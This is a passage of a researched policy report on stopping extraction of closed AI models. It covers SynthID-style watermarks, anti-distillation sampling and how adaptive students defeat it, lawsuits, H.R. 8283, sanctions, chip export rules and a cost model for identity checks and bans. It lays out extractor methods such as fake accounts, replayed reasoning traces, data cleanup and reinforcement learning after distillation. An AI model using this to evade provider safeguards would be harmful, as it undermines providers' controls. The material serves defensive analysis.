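On 14 August 2026, Anthropic announced that future Claude models would watermark their text with a version of SynthID-Text. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the EU's AI Act as the reason, since it requires providers to mark AI-generated content. The post doesn't mention distillation. The Indian Express' *Will Anthropic's new AI text watermarking method make Claude's responses worse?* reports that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft have signed the same EU code of practice, so most of the models that extractors want to copy should soon mark their outputs in some way.

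There are several reasons to doubt that Anthropic could learn much by testing suspected student models for Claude's watermark.

The first is timing. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* promises that models released in the EU from 2 August 2026 will mark their output from launch, and that older models will follow. The campaigns for which Anthropic gave totals in its September report had all taken place by the end of July, so the text they collected probably carries no mark.

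The mark is also weakest in the material extractors want most. It applies only to texts of more than 200 tokens, and Anthropic says that code generally carries less of it than other writing because code often has to be exact. A program can carry the mark in its comments but hardly anywhere else.

Whether a student model would inherit the mark depends on how many preceding words affect the pattern. Anthropic says only that the pattern depends on the key and "a few words that come before". If "a few" means two or more, the SynthID-Text results in the table suggest that the mark would be undetectable in an ordinary student's text, even in a sample of a million tokens.

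If a student model did test positive, the mark couldn't show which account leaked the text, because it contains nothing about the user, the organisation or the conversation. That is good for privacy. The mark also couldn't show that anybody had extracted anything, because people publish what Claude writes for them, and a lab that trains on ordinary web pages will take in some of it. A provider would have to argue that the signal was too strong to have come from web pages alone, which nobody can judge without knowing how strong it is in models that learned only from the web. The mark would therefore be one piece of evidence in a legal dispute and could not settle it.

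An accused lab would want to check the result, but at present it can't. Stellman (2026), in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, notes that in late November most people still had no way to test for Claude's mark. Anthropic has promised a detection service. That would help an honest defendant, but extractors could also use it to check whether their cleaned data still carried the mark.

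### Anti-distillation sampling

The second approach is to make outputs harder to learn from. In *Antidistillation Sampling*, Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) aimed to have the teacher model choose tokens that are still plausible but make a student model worse when it trains on them.

The provider doesn't know which student the extractor will use, so it works with a stand-in, the proxy student, with parameters $\theta$. It also needs a measure $\ell(\theta)$ of how badly the proxy does on some task, such as a set of maths problems. Now imagine that the proxy takes one small training step, of size $\eta$, on a candidate token $x$. The harm that this does is

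$$\Delta(x) = \ell\big(\theta + \eta \nabla \log p_\theta(x)\big) - \ell(\theta).$$

If $\Delta(x)$ is positive, learning to write $x$ here makes the proxy worse at the task. The teacher, whose own probabilities are $p_T$, then draws its next token with probability proportional to

$$\exp\left(\frac{\log p_T(x)}{\tau} + \lambda \Delta(x)\right).$$

The first term is ordinary sampling, where the temperature $\tau$ controls how random the choice is. The second gives a bonus to harmful tokens, and $\lambda$ sets its size. If two tokens are otherwise equally likely and one has a bonus larger by 1, the teacher chooses it 73% of the time.

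Calculated directly, this would be hopelessly slow. The provider would need a training step and a full test of the proxy for every token in the vocabulary, each time the teacher wrote a word. Savani and colleagues found a shortcut. For small steps, $\Delta(x)$ is proportional to the product of two gradients, and it doesn't matter which of the two one follows. So the provider calculates once the direction $v = \nabla \ell(\theta)$ in which the proxy gets worse at the task, and saves a second copy of the proxy that it has moved slightly that way. Then

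$$\Delta(x) \propto \frac{\log p_{\theta + \epsilon v}(x) - \log p_\theta(x)}{\epsilon}.$$

The harmful tokens are the ones that the slightly damaged copy gives a higher probability than the original does. Finding them takes two runs of a small model per token.

In the main experiment, the teacher had 7 billion parameters, and the proxy and the student had 3 billion each but came from different families. The experiment compared anti-distillation sampling with raising the temperature, which makes the teacher's writing sloppier for everyone. When the student's accuracy was pushed below its level before distillation, the teacher's accuracy was 20% with a raised temperature and still 70% with anti-distillation sampling.

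That is a large improvement over a crude baseline, but a company would not want to advertise a figure of 70%. In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) summarise the trade-off as a loss of about 40% for the student and about 20% for the teacher.

Savani and colleagues also printed some of the teacher's traces, which show what a customer would be buying better than the percentages do. At a setting where the teacher got 82% of problems right, one trace contains a sensible solution to a word problem, apart from a wrong number that is later corrected and a stray "beverage" near the end. At 71%, another trace starts with the word "fiber" repeated, followed by a statement that the model isn't designed to help with sales calculations and then a correct solution. At 28%, the trace is mostly incoherent English and Chinese.

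*Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) calls the middle case "anti-distillation hacking". The answer stays right but the reasoning becomes incoherent, so the usual accuracy score doesn't reflect the damage. The paper proposes a method that keeps the reasoning fluent. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) has a similar aim and concentrates on the few sentences in a trace that most influence what follows. It reports that student models still did worse after training on the altered traces. Fluency matters for the defence as well as for the customer, because extractors check the quality of what they collect and can easily filter out text like "fiber fiber fiber".

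### Retrained teachers and rewritten traces

Anti-distillation sampling leaves the teacher's parameters alone. DOGe, a method from 2025, changes them. According to *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025), it fine-tunes the teacher on two goals at once: to keep writing good answers, and to move its probabilities as far as possible from those of a proxy student. With $\beta$ as the weight of the second goal, the teacher minimises roughly

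$$L_{\text{answers}} - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}(\text{teacher}, \text{proxy}),$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Readers pay for this too. *Hiding in Plain Sight* finds that DOGe's traces change the subject abruptly or repeat themselves in other words. A provider that wanted to spare its trusted customers would also have to run two versions of the model, whereas it can switch anti-distillation sampling on or off for each request.

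A provider can instead rewrite the trace after the teacher finishes, as *Information-Preserving Reformulation* proposes with a method called PART. This leaves the teacher's ability to reach correct answers unchanged. The evidence for PART also covers larger students, of up to 32 billion parameters, while the tests of anti-distillation sampling and DOGe that the paper reviews used students below 4 billion.

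All of these methods were designed mainly for reasoning traces, which the big American providers already withhold, so altering the traces would add little protection. To get more, these providers would have to alter the answers, code and tool use that customers pay for.

### Students that adapt

In most of the early tests, the extractor sends each question once, trains on the answers and then stops. *DistillGuard* (2026) evaluated nine configurations of defences that alter outputs on three benchmarks, and found that most gave limited protection even against an extractor this simple.

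Libon and colleagues repeated the anti-distillation sampling experiment with the same models and 5,231 questions, but cleaned up the collected text before training. The cleanup needs no extra requests, and it raised the student above its original accuracy at every setting where the teacher kept at least 70%. At the weaker settings, an extractor that sent twice as many requests as it had questions recovered almost everything. At the 10 cents per exchange assumed earlier, the extra requests would cost about $520.

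Libon and colleagues' best argument concerns the defence's stronger settings. If the defence makes the teacher wrong more often, honest customers have to ask again until they get a usable answer, and an extractor can do the same. They therefore allowed the extractor as many requests as an honest customer would need, and the student recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy at these settings. A rate limit tight enough to preserve the defence would also stop honest customers from working around its errors.

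One extra way of steering the teacher's answer, which some APIs offer and others have removed, added about five percentage points to the student's accuracy. A defence tested behind one API may therefore work less well when deployed behind another.

In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) question a different assumption, that the extractor stops training after distillation, which few serious labs would do. The researchers trained students with half a billion parameters on outputs from a teacher that used three strengths of anti-distillation sampling, then gave every student the same reinforcement learning. The table shows their results alongside those of Libon and colleagues.

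| Test | Teacher's loss of accuracy | Student straight after distillation | Student that adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libon and colleagues, high-utility settings | about 20% | loses about 40% | recovers nearly all, with as many requests as an honest customer needs |
| Javaheri and colleagues, low strength | 10% | does worse | almost no loss after reinforcement learning |
| Javaheri and colleagues, mild strength | 30% | does worse | almost no loss after reinforcement learning |
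| Javaheri and colleagues, high strength | 86% | does much worse | loss remains |

The defence works in the last row, but only because the teacher has become so bad that students can learn little from it. In the two rows above, the students ended up better than a student trained with reinforcement learning but no distillation, so even the spoiled data was worth collecting.

The explanation is that reinforcement learning can reward a correct solution only if the student sometimes finds one. A student that solves a problem 2% of the time will usually fail it on an ordinary test, but it has a 73% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts, and training can build on that success. Javaheri and colleagues found that distillation helps mainly by widening the range of problems that the student can solve occasionally. Anti-distillation sampling lowers the ordinary score, which is what earlier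 evaluations measured, but apparently leaves much of this wider range intact. The team found the same pattern with withheld reasoning, where traces rebuilt from summaries were about as useful as the full ones once the student had gone through reinforcement learning.

These experiments were small. No student that went through both stages had more than 3 billion parameters, and all the problems were mathematical. But the labs in the 2026 disclosures can afford the extra training, and there is no obvious reason why a larger student would be worse at recovering. For now, the burden of proof is on anyone who claims that such a defence would work against these labs.

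### Use by providers and the cost to customers

Neither Libon and colleagues nor Javaheri and colleagues name a company that uses anti-distillation sampling, a defensively retrained teacher or deliberately spoiled answers on its customers. Of the measures already deployed, they discuss reasoning summaries most. In early 2026, the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, leaked. According to Libon and colleagues, a blogger who analysed it found that the API silently added definitions of fake tools to some sessions. A student model trained on transcripts of those sessions might learn to call tools that don't exist. This account is second-hand, and it doesn't show whether the fake tools ever hindered anyone.

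Watermarks are widely used partly because they have little effect on the quality of the answers customers get. According to Anthropic, Google served watermarked answers to some Gemini users and found no significant difference in their ratings. Anthropic also saw no effect in its own tests. Both companies were judging their own products, but the results are plausible because watermarking only changes how each word is picked from the model's existing candidates.

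Javaheri and colleagues think that if spoiling outputs caused even a 10% relative loss of accuracy, it would probably be too much for a provider to accept. A model that gets 90% of tasks right would fall to 81%, nearly doubling the failures customers see. In a competitive market, customers would move to a better model that was easier to copy. They make an exception for narrow subjects. For example, Claude Fable 5 refuses many cybersecurity requests, which reportedly frustrated a rival that wanted to train on its answers, and most customers never notice.

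One compromise is to spoil the outputs only for suspected extractors, as the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) proposes a method that corrupts the style of the answers, because earlier research had found that much of what student models gain from reasoning traces comes from copying their style. The method is applied only to users the provider has judged illegitimate, so ordinary customers get unaltered answers. An extractor may keep paying for bad data for weeks, whereas a ban would have led it to open a new account immediately.

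The defence is therefore only as good as the judgement about the user, which has to come from the identity checks and detection systems described earlier. Wrongly degrading a developer's answers is also worse than wrongly closing their account, because they aren't told and so can't appeal, and they may spend days looking for the fault in their own code.

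## Legal action and government measures

A provider that has found an extractor can also sue it or ask the government to punish it. No American law expressly forbids distillation, as Hansen (2026) points out in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, so a lawsuit would have to rely on laws written for other disputes.

### What a provider could sue for

The table gives the five most likely claims under American law.

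| Claim | What the provider would have to prove | What it could win |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | the customer accepted the terms, broke them and caused a loss | compensation, sometimes an order to stop |
| Theft of trade secrets | the material was valuable because it was secret, the provider took reasonable steps to protect it, and the extractor got it by improper means | its own losses and the extractor's gains, or a royalty; up to twice as much again if the theft was wilful and malicious; an order to stop |
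| Copyright infringement | the extractor copied a protected work that the provider owns | losses and the infringer's profits, or sums fixed by statute; an order to stop |
| Computer misuse | the extractor had no authorisation or exceeded it, usually with at least $5,000 of loss in a year | compensation, an order to stop |
| Circumvention | the extractor got around a technical lock on a copyrighted work | losses and profits, or $200 to $2,500 per act; an order to stop |

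The most direct legal action against model extraction is a claim for breach of contract. According to Cornelißen, Anthropic's usage policy forbids training any AI model on Claude's outputs without permission, and section D.4 of its commercial terms forbids using the service to build a competing product or train a competing model. OpenAI also bans using its outputs for competing models. A customer who trains a rival model on the answers clearly breaks these terms.

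An accused lab could still argue that the terms are unenforceable. In 2024 a federal judge in California, William Alsup, dismissed a suit by the social network X against Bright Data, a company that copied public posts in bulk. X didn't own the posts, and the judge thought it was using its terms to create a private copyright system. Anthropic doesn't own Claude's answers either, but it would have a better case than X because the answers aren't public and Claude wrote each one for a customer who had agreed to the terms.

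Providers would find it hard to claim ordinary answers as trade secrets, because they sell them to almost anyone. They have a stronger claim to hidden reasoning, and encrypting the traces and training models not to reveal them helps show that they took reasonable steps to keep them secret. A lab accused of extraction could argue that querying a model is a form of reverse engineering, which the law allows, but using false identities would weaken that defence because the statute counts misrepresentation as an improper means. Providers could also cite *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), in which a competitor's software collected more than 43 million insurance quotes from a company's website that gave them out free, one at a time. A federal appeals court held that taking so many could be theft of a trade secret, even though anyone could have asked for each quote.

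Copyright looks like the weakest claim. American copyright law protects only works with a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in 2025, so text that Claude writes by itself probably has no copyright. If a customer's contribution creates any rights, Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms leave them with the customer. The student model also doesn't contain a copy of the teacher's parameters.

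Liability under computer-misuse law depends on how the extractor gained access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that a police officer who looked up a licence plate for money had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was allowed to use the database. By the same reasoning, a customer with a valid account doesn't exceed authorised access by training a model on the answers. An extractor that uses stolen API keys has a much weaker defence. So does one that returns after a ban, since another federal court held in 2016 that a company broke the law by continuing to collect data from Facebook after being told to stop and blocked.

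The rule against circumvention probably doesn't apply to the replay attacks. It covers bypassing a technical protection as well as breaking one, but the protection has to guard a copyrighted work, and a reasoning trace written by a model probably isn't one. If the rule did apply, and each of the 16,000 requests in OpenAI's July spike had succeeded and counted as a separate act, the statutory damages would be between $3.2 million and $40 million.

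### Why a lawsuit would be difficult

As of early December 2026, there seem to be no reports of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google suing an accused lab over distillation, though a sealed or little-noticed lawsuit is possible. Two American cases are fairly similar. In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unnamed people over a service that used stolen API keys to reach OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud. Within months it named four of them, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. The service's customers made harmful images rather than training data, but its methods were much like a transfer station's. In February 2025 OpenEvidence, which makes an AI tool for doctors, sued a competitor, accusing it of posing as a medical professional and tricking the tool into revealing its hidden instructions.

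Companies can sue a Chinese lab in American courts, as three film studios did in California in 2025 when they sued MiniMax over its video generator. Collecting damages is harder, because the United States and China have no treaty on enforcing each other's court judgments. Alibaba's shares trade in New York and it has business there that it wants to keep, so it has more reason to respond to an American court than a lab with no American assets does.

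I think proof is a bigger problem. A provider would have to show that the lab controlled the accounts, received the answers and trained on them. The provider's logs can prove only the first point at best, and most of the remaining evidence is on the lab's computers. American courts can order a defendant to hand over such records, but China's Data Security Law forbids sending data stored in China to a foreign court without official approval. A trial would also pressure the provider to explain how it recognised the campaign, which it would rather keep secret.

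Damages are another difficulty. At the 10 cents per exchange assumed earlier, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges were worth about $15 million, and whatever Alibaba's operators paid would reduce the loss. The main harm is the business that a provider loses to a cheaper rival, but the provider would have to show how much of that loss came from distillation rather than the rival's own work. A trade-secret claim avoids some of this difficulty by letting the provider recover what the lab saved. An order to stop using the student model would be worth more to the provider than damages, but the lab may have published the weights by then, and a court can't recall every copy.

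Identity records help with the early steps by giving the provider a named defendant and a record that this defendant accepted the terms. That may be enough for a contract claim against a data vendor or a corporate customer with assets. If the account holder is a student who was paid $30 to show a passport, the provider has a valid claim, but the student can't pay the damages. To hold the lab liable, the provider would have to show that the student acted on the lab's behalf, or that the lab knew about the contract and caused the student to break it. Payment records might prove one of these, but a selfie won't. A lab that bought saved conversations may never have accepted any terms. If someone used stolen keys, the records identify the victim of the theft.

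### The bill against model extraction

Governments can act against an extractor without having a contract with it, and they can use evidence that a company would never see. The proposal in Congress that goes furthest is H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, which Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 15 April. According to its official title, the bill aims to prevent foreign adversaries from threatening national security by "extracting key technical features" of closed-source American models. A week later, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 43 votes to none, according to The Lobby News' bill tracker, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. Neither chamber had passed the bill by then, and Hansen was still urging Congress to pass it in mid-November. Just Security's *From Diagnosis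 to Deterrence*, an analysis from the spring, said that Congress might add it to the annual defence bill.

H.R. 8283, as introduced, defines a model extraction attack as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities in order to replicate, develop, train or improve another model. The querying must also do at least one of these things:

- get round access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions;
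- use fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials;
- break terms that specifically forbid using the outputs to build or improve another model.

A provider that checks identities would find it easier to show the first two. The government could infer the purpose from circumstances such as the volume and timing of the queries, coordinated accounts, or a match with another model's development schedule. Providers already use much the same signs for detection, with the same risk of mistakes.

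The definition depends on how someone queried the model. A lab might therefore fall outside it if it bought transcripts from people who had used Claude honestly, as Anthropic says SenseTime did through data vendors.

The bill would give the State Department 180 days after enactment to determine who has carried out such attacks and who runs the account networks behind them. The department would publish the attackers' names. A committee of government agencies would then vote on whether to put companies on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign parties that need a licence to receive American technology. The committee would also vote on affiliates at least half owned by a named company. Separately, the president could freeze the companies' American property.

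The bill's literal wording requires the Entity List vote only for attacks that happen after the first assessment is complete. The campaigns of 2026 would count towards the public list and a possible freeze but wouldn't force a vote. The committee could still list the companies behind them under its existing powers. I can't tell whether the drafters meant this as a last warning to the labs or wrote the clause badly.

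According to Just Security, the assessment may be more useful than the penalties, because the public evidence so far has come mostly from the companies making the complaints. A government finding about how much distillation contributed to a particular model would be harder to dismiss.

### Who else the bill would cover

Critics worry that broad rules would also cover ordinary research and engineering. H.R. 8283 partly addresses this concern by excluding any training that the model's owner permits, which it describes as a legitimate research method. But the owner decides what to permit, and Anthropic requires permission for training on Claude's answers even when the resulting model doesn't compete with Claude. If a hospital in Germany used Claude's answers without permission to train a small program that sorts its letters, the training would meet the bill's definition of a model extraction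 attack.

The bill would also make the hospital an "entity of concern". That term covers companies from China, Russia and any other countries the State Department designates, and a separate clause adds any foreign person who attempts an extraction attack on an American model. The government is unlikely to freeze a hospital's assets over this, but a private company could widen the reach of a sanctions law by editing its terms of service. Congress could fix this by limiting the definition of an extraction attack to cases involving competing models, or by requiring fraud or large-scale evasion as well as a breach of the terms of service.

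Pat Harrigan, a Republican, and George Whitesides, a Democrat, introduced the second bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, on 22 October 2026. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that it would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write voluntary standards for preventing distillation attacks by entities from Russia, China, Iran and North Korea. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* also lists Cuba. The bill would leave NIST to first define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the sharing among open models that has helped the field.

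The bill went to the House science committee. According to MeriTalk, NIST would have to start talking to companies within 180 days of enactment and publish the standards within a year of establishing them, but the bill sets no deadline for developing them. It would not require any provider to check its customers.

### Permission to share warnings

Companies may also want the government to reassure them that they can legally share information about distillation. Just Security cites an April Bloomberg report that providers share little about it because they don't know what competition law allows. According to the article, courts would probably allow companies to exchange narrow technical details, but cautious company lawyers will want clearer guidance first.

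In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that competition law shouldn't prevent companies from sharing information about cyberattacks, and Congress wrote that protection into law a year later. The Law Reform Institute has asked the two agencies for a similar statement on distillation. I think this is one of the easier government measures, and it would help with campaigns that move between providers. An exemption covering only technical indicators would be enough.

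In an April memo, the White House promised to tell companies what the government learns about extraction attempts and to help them coordinate. It also said it would explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. The next day, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

### Sanctions and the accusation over Kimi K3

The most specific American accusation came from Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. On 22 July 2026, he wrote that the government had information that Moonshot "distilled Anthropic's Fable" to develop Kimi K3, according to The Straits Times' *White House accuses China's Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI*. He said Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched quickly between ways of reaching American models. He also alleged that it had acquired servers with Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips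 and used others in Thailand, probably to train its models.

Hamit (2026) reports in *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* that some experts doubted Fable could have been the main source of K3's abilities, because the two models were released so close together. This is a fair objection, but it is weaker against the claim that Fable's answers made a smaller contribution, because a lab can fine-tune a nearly finished model in the last weeks before release.

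The day before Kratsios's post, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States could sanction foreign companies for such theft. He claimed that officials were "finding watermarks" of American models on many Chinese ones. It isn't clear what he meant. Anthropic didn't announce its text watermark until August, so he may have meant another company's watermark, or used the word loosely to say that Chinese models write like American ones.

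Hamit reports that Bessent also mentioned the Entity List. According to Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, a panel of government agencies had already approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms in June, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. In November the Commerce Department listed a Singapore-based unit of Alibaba, the chip company Megaspeed and five other firms, citing a significant risk of diverting advanced chips to unauthorised users (Eastland and Diaz, *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*). Alibaba denies having diverted chips. The listing was unrelated to distillation, and Hansen's article from the same month still treats sanctions on the accused labs as something to hope for.

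It is also uncertain how much a listing would hinder extraction. Hansen says it would require American AI companies to block traffic from a listed firm's internet addresses, but the rule the article links to is the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which the Commerce Department rescinded in November. Anthropic already refuses to serve Chinese companies, and a listed lab could keep using transfer stations. The listing would do more damage by cutting off chips and making foreign suppliers nervous. A full freeze would go further and might hurt American firms too, because many have built products on open Chinese models. Just Security also mentions industry complaints about the screening cloud companies would have to do.

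Just Security nevertheless argues that optional sanctions are better than automatic ones, because the president can offer to withhold them if the labs stop. That works only if the labs believe the threat, and the decision in June gave them a reason to doubt it. The president could also use the same discretion to trade sanctions for a tariff deal.

### Customer checks required by law

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put an interim rule into force on 19 November 2026 that requires companies to find out who their customers are, though it concerns chips. The rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power abroad that they couldn't import (BIS, 2026).

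According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that will give companies from China or certain other countries more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the export rules' measure of computing power. That is roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips, which score about 15,800 each. Suppliers are expected to keep records of the data centre's know-your-customer (KYC) checks, including whether Chinese parties directly or indirectly own or control its customers. If the data centre won't answer the supplier's questions, the supplier must resolve the matter before going ahead.

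Anthropic's and OpenAI's published requirements don't mention this ownership check. The rule covers access through intermediaries, and according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a supplier can't protect itself by not asking. The rule works for data centres because relatively few customers rent 760 advanced chips, whereas extraction campaigns use thousands of small accounts.

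The rule would mainly affect distillation at the training stage, after the answers have left the provider. A lab with stolen reasoning traces still has to train on them, and renting chips in Thailand, as Moonshot allegedly did, would now be riskier for everyone involved. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Thailand and four other countries, with an exception for some American-owned buyers. Lawyers may argue about whether the rule covers hosted models. A customer who buys answers through an API isn't renting chips in the usual sense, but Jones Day says a licence is also needed when remote access is used to train or supply models for the restricted companies. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

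The government has apparently taken a far stricter approach with one AI company. Hansen links to a Cloud Security Alliance note from June 2026, which says that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic to get an export licence before letting any foreign national use either of two models. The order would have covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic would also have had to check the nationality of those models' users, and its ordinary check wouldn't have been enough because it accepts driving licences, which generally don't show citizenship. This account is second-hand and doesn't establish how long the order lasted. No general American rule seems to require AI companies to verify everyone who uses their APIs.

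### China's response

China's government rejects the accusations and, according to Hamit, attributes the country's progress in AI to domestic research, investment and international cooperation. In September 2026 it also threatened "countermeasures" if the United States used the allegations as a pretext to contain Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware, which gives no details. Even a vague threat can matter, because the US administration has already shelved over 100 listings to avoid friction with Beijing.

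Chinese state media have also published a more general defence. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, who calls distillation a common way to compress models and accuses Anthropic of kicking away the ladder. He is right about the technique, but Anthropic is complaining about false accounts and missing permission, which his quoted remarks don't address. Tian used to head a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months later of buying transcripts. The article also says that Anthropic is using litigation to protect its monopoly, although the accusation it reports was made in a letter.

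### The companies' own training data

The companies accusing Chinese labs of extraction trained their own models on other people's work, often without permission. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class action over more than seven million pirated books. Computer Weekly lists other cases, including a $3 billion suit by music publishers, who say Anthropic pirated more than 20,000 songs, and 12 copyright cases against OpenAI that a panel of judges combined in New York. Computer Weekly asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google how the Chinese labs' behaviour differed from their own, but got no answer.

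Anthropic has previously argued that it doesn't need permission to train on copyrighted works, which makes it harder to see why others should need permission to train on a chatbot's output. In 2023 it told the US Copyright Office that such training is fair use, because the model only analyses statistical relationships and doesn't prevent the sale of the originals. It later told a court that it couldn't have licensed enough text to train a model like Claude "at any price".

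One reply is that the two cases differ in how the companies got the material. Judge Alsup, who had ruled against X, also heard the books case. He decided in June 2025 that training on the books was fair use but that building a library from pirated copies was not. The settlement therefore paid authors for the piracy, at around $3,000 a book. Anthropic can consistently say that training is lawful and fraud is not, and that the Chinese labs used false names and stolen cards and broke contracts. But to argue this, Anthropic has to admit that it once got its own material improperly, and the argument gives it little ground to object when a lab trains on Claude's text found on public websites.

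Another reply, made by Anthropic, is that Claude doesn't replace the books it learned from, whereas a model distilled from Claude is meant to do the same work as Claude for less money. I find this fairly persuasive for novels, but less so for the work of journalists, programmers and illustrators, some of whom now compete with models that learned from it.

The objection would probably not save an accused lab in court. Judges can refuse to help a plaintiff who has acted improperly, under the doctrine of "unclean hands", but the misconduct normally has to concern the same dispute, and Anthropic's pirated books did not harm Moonshot. The objection may carry more weight in Congress, which would be creating a special protection for text that AI companies produce but don't own, after those companies fought authors over text the authors did own. A rule aimed at fraudulent accounts would be easier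 to defend than one that treats learning from a model's answers as theft.

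## Choosing a combination and testing whether it works

A provider can't run all of these defences at full strength, because each takes engineering time and most inconvenience honest customers. It has to choose which ones to use, and the order in which it introduces them matters. A court case, for example, needs records that the provider began keeping long before it identified a defendant.

### An order of work

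The provider would start by listing the abilities that a competitor would want to copy, such as long coding tasks, and every output that reveals them. Libon and colleagues use the term "interface profile" for what a customer can send, what the provider does to the model's output, and what comes back. Writing down this profile is useful because the cheapest defence may be to drop a feature that helps extractors and that few customers need. Prefill, which lets a customer write the first words of the model's answer, may be such a feature. Anthropic removed it starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, though perhaps for other reasons, while DeepSeek's API still offers it.

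The next step is to estimate how many outputs an extractor would need. The provider is best placed to do this because it can distil its own model without breaking anyone's terms. It could train student models on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 outputs and see where the improvement levels off. If 1,000 examples are enough for some skill, limits on volume won't protect that skill, and the provider should change what the outputs contain instead.

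Libon and colleagues separate an extractor's query budget, the number of requests it can send, from its data budget, the number of different prompts it has. Good prompts take work to write, so an extractor may run short of them before it runs short of accounts. But according to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek relayed their customers' requests, so they did not have to write those prompts themselves. A provider defending against companies like these should assume they have plenty of prompts.

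Reasoning traces deserve protection before answers do. Detection comes next, because classifiers work best against attempts to get around that protection.

The provider can also use detection to decide whom to ask for identification. It could ask customers who queue very large batches, resellers, and accounts with several flags, but not a hobbyist who sends thirty requests a week.

The last step is to keep evidence, and which evidence is useful depends on the legal claim the provider might bring. LawAI, a research institute for AI law, considers a trade-secret claim very unlikely to succeed against distillation as the labs describe it. It sees more promise in a computer-misuse claim where the extractor used false identities or got around access limits. The useful records are therefore the identity document the customer showed, the version of the terms they accepted, the notice of any ban,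 and signs that the same operator came back. Keeping all this for every customer would make a leak much worse, so a provider could keep full files only for accounts it has closed for extraction and delete the others on a schedule.

### What each defence contributes

| Defence | What it stops | What it misses | Cost to legitimate users | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document and selfie checks | disposable accounts, cheap replacements after a ban | recruited people, shared accounts, purchased logs | privacy; some honest people fail | poor: no published count of extractors stopped |
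| Ownership and end-use checks on businesses | shell companies, resellers that hide their users | networks of small accounts | paperwork, mostly for firms | poor: arguments and analogies |
| Usage caps and charges | heavy use of a few accounts, repeated probing | large networks with little traffic per account | low for most, higher for heavy users | fair: follows from reported campaign volumes, but no trial |
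| Classifiers for requests | attempts to draw out hidden reasoning | ordinary questions with useful answers | occasional wrongful blocks | companies' own measurements |
| Linking and banning accounts | coordinated networks | careful operators, relayed customers | wrongful bans | companies' own counts, without accuracy |
| Hidden, account-bound reasoning | collection and replay of exact traces | answers, summaries, reconstructed traces | less insight into errors; software changes | fairly good: company tests, outside attacks, small student studies |
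| Watermarks | nothing directly, but may support an accusation | code, short texts, rewritten or mixed data | very low | published experiments with mixed results |
| Anti-distillation output | students trained once on uncleaned data | extractors that clean the data or train further | worse answers | published experiments, mostly unfavourable |
| Lawsuits and sanctions | firms with assets or business to lose | labs out of reach, training nobody can prove | record-keeping; broad rules may cover research | no known judgment on distillation |

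The most careful published tests are of watermarks and anti-distillation output, because researchers can run them on a few rented processors. Nobody outside the companies can test identity checks, so the lack of evidence for those checks does not show that they fail. A provider that relied only on the published literature would give too much attention to the defences that are easiest to study.

### Identity checks and quick bans together

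The cost formula from the discussion of identity checks shows why some of these defences are worth more in combination. An extractor that needs $N$ exchanges and gets $q$ from each account, with each account costing $c$, pays $N/q \times c$ for accounts. In the table, $N$ is one million. The account prices and the lower value of $q$, 20, are assumptions, while 667 exchanges per account is the average from Anthropic's February disclosure.

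| Price of an account | Cost of accounts at 667 exchanges each | Cost of accounts at 20 exchanges each |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | about $1,500 | $50,000 |
| $50 | about $75,000 | $2.5 million |

At the lower yield, the extractor needs 50,000 accounts instead of about 1,500. The exchanges cost another $100,000 in every case, assuming 10 cents each.

Identity checks alone add about $73,500 to the extractor's costs, and faster bans alone add about $48,500. Together they add almost $2.5 million, about 20 times the sum of their separate effects. A provider that tested only one of them could reasonably conclude that it was barely worth adopting.

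The accounts would also be hard to get, whatever the extractor paid. If each person could verify only once, the extractor would need 50,000 willing people, about twice the number of accounts that Anthropic counted across three labs.

Is a yield of 20 realistic? It doesn't require a ban after 20 requests. If an account lasts for $k$ attempts and a share $s$ of them gets past the classifiers, then

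$$q = k \times s.$$

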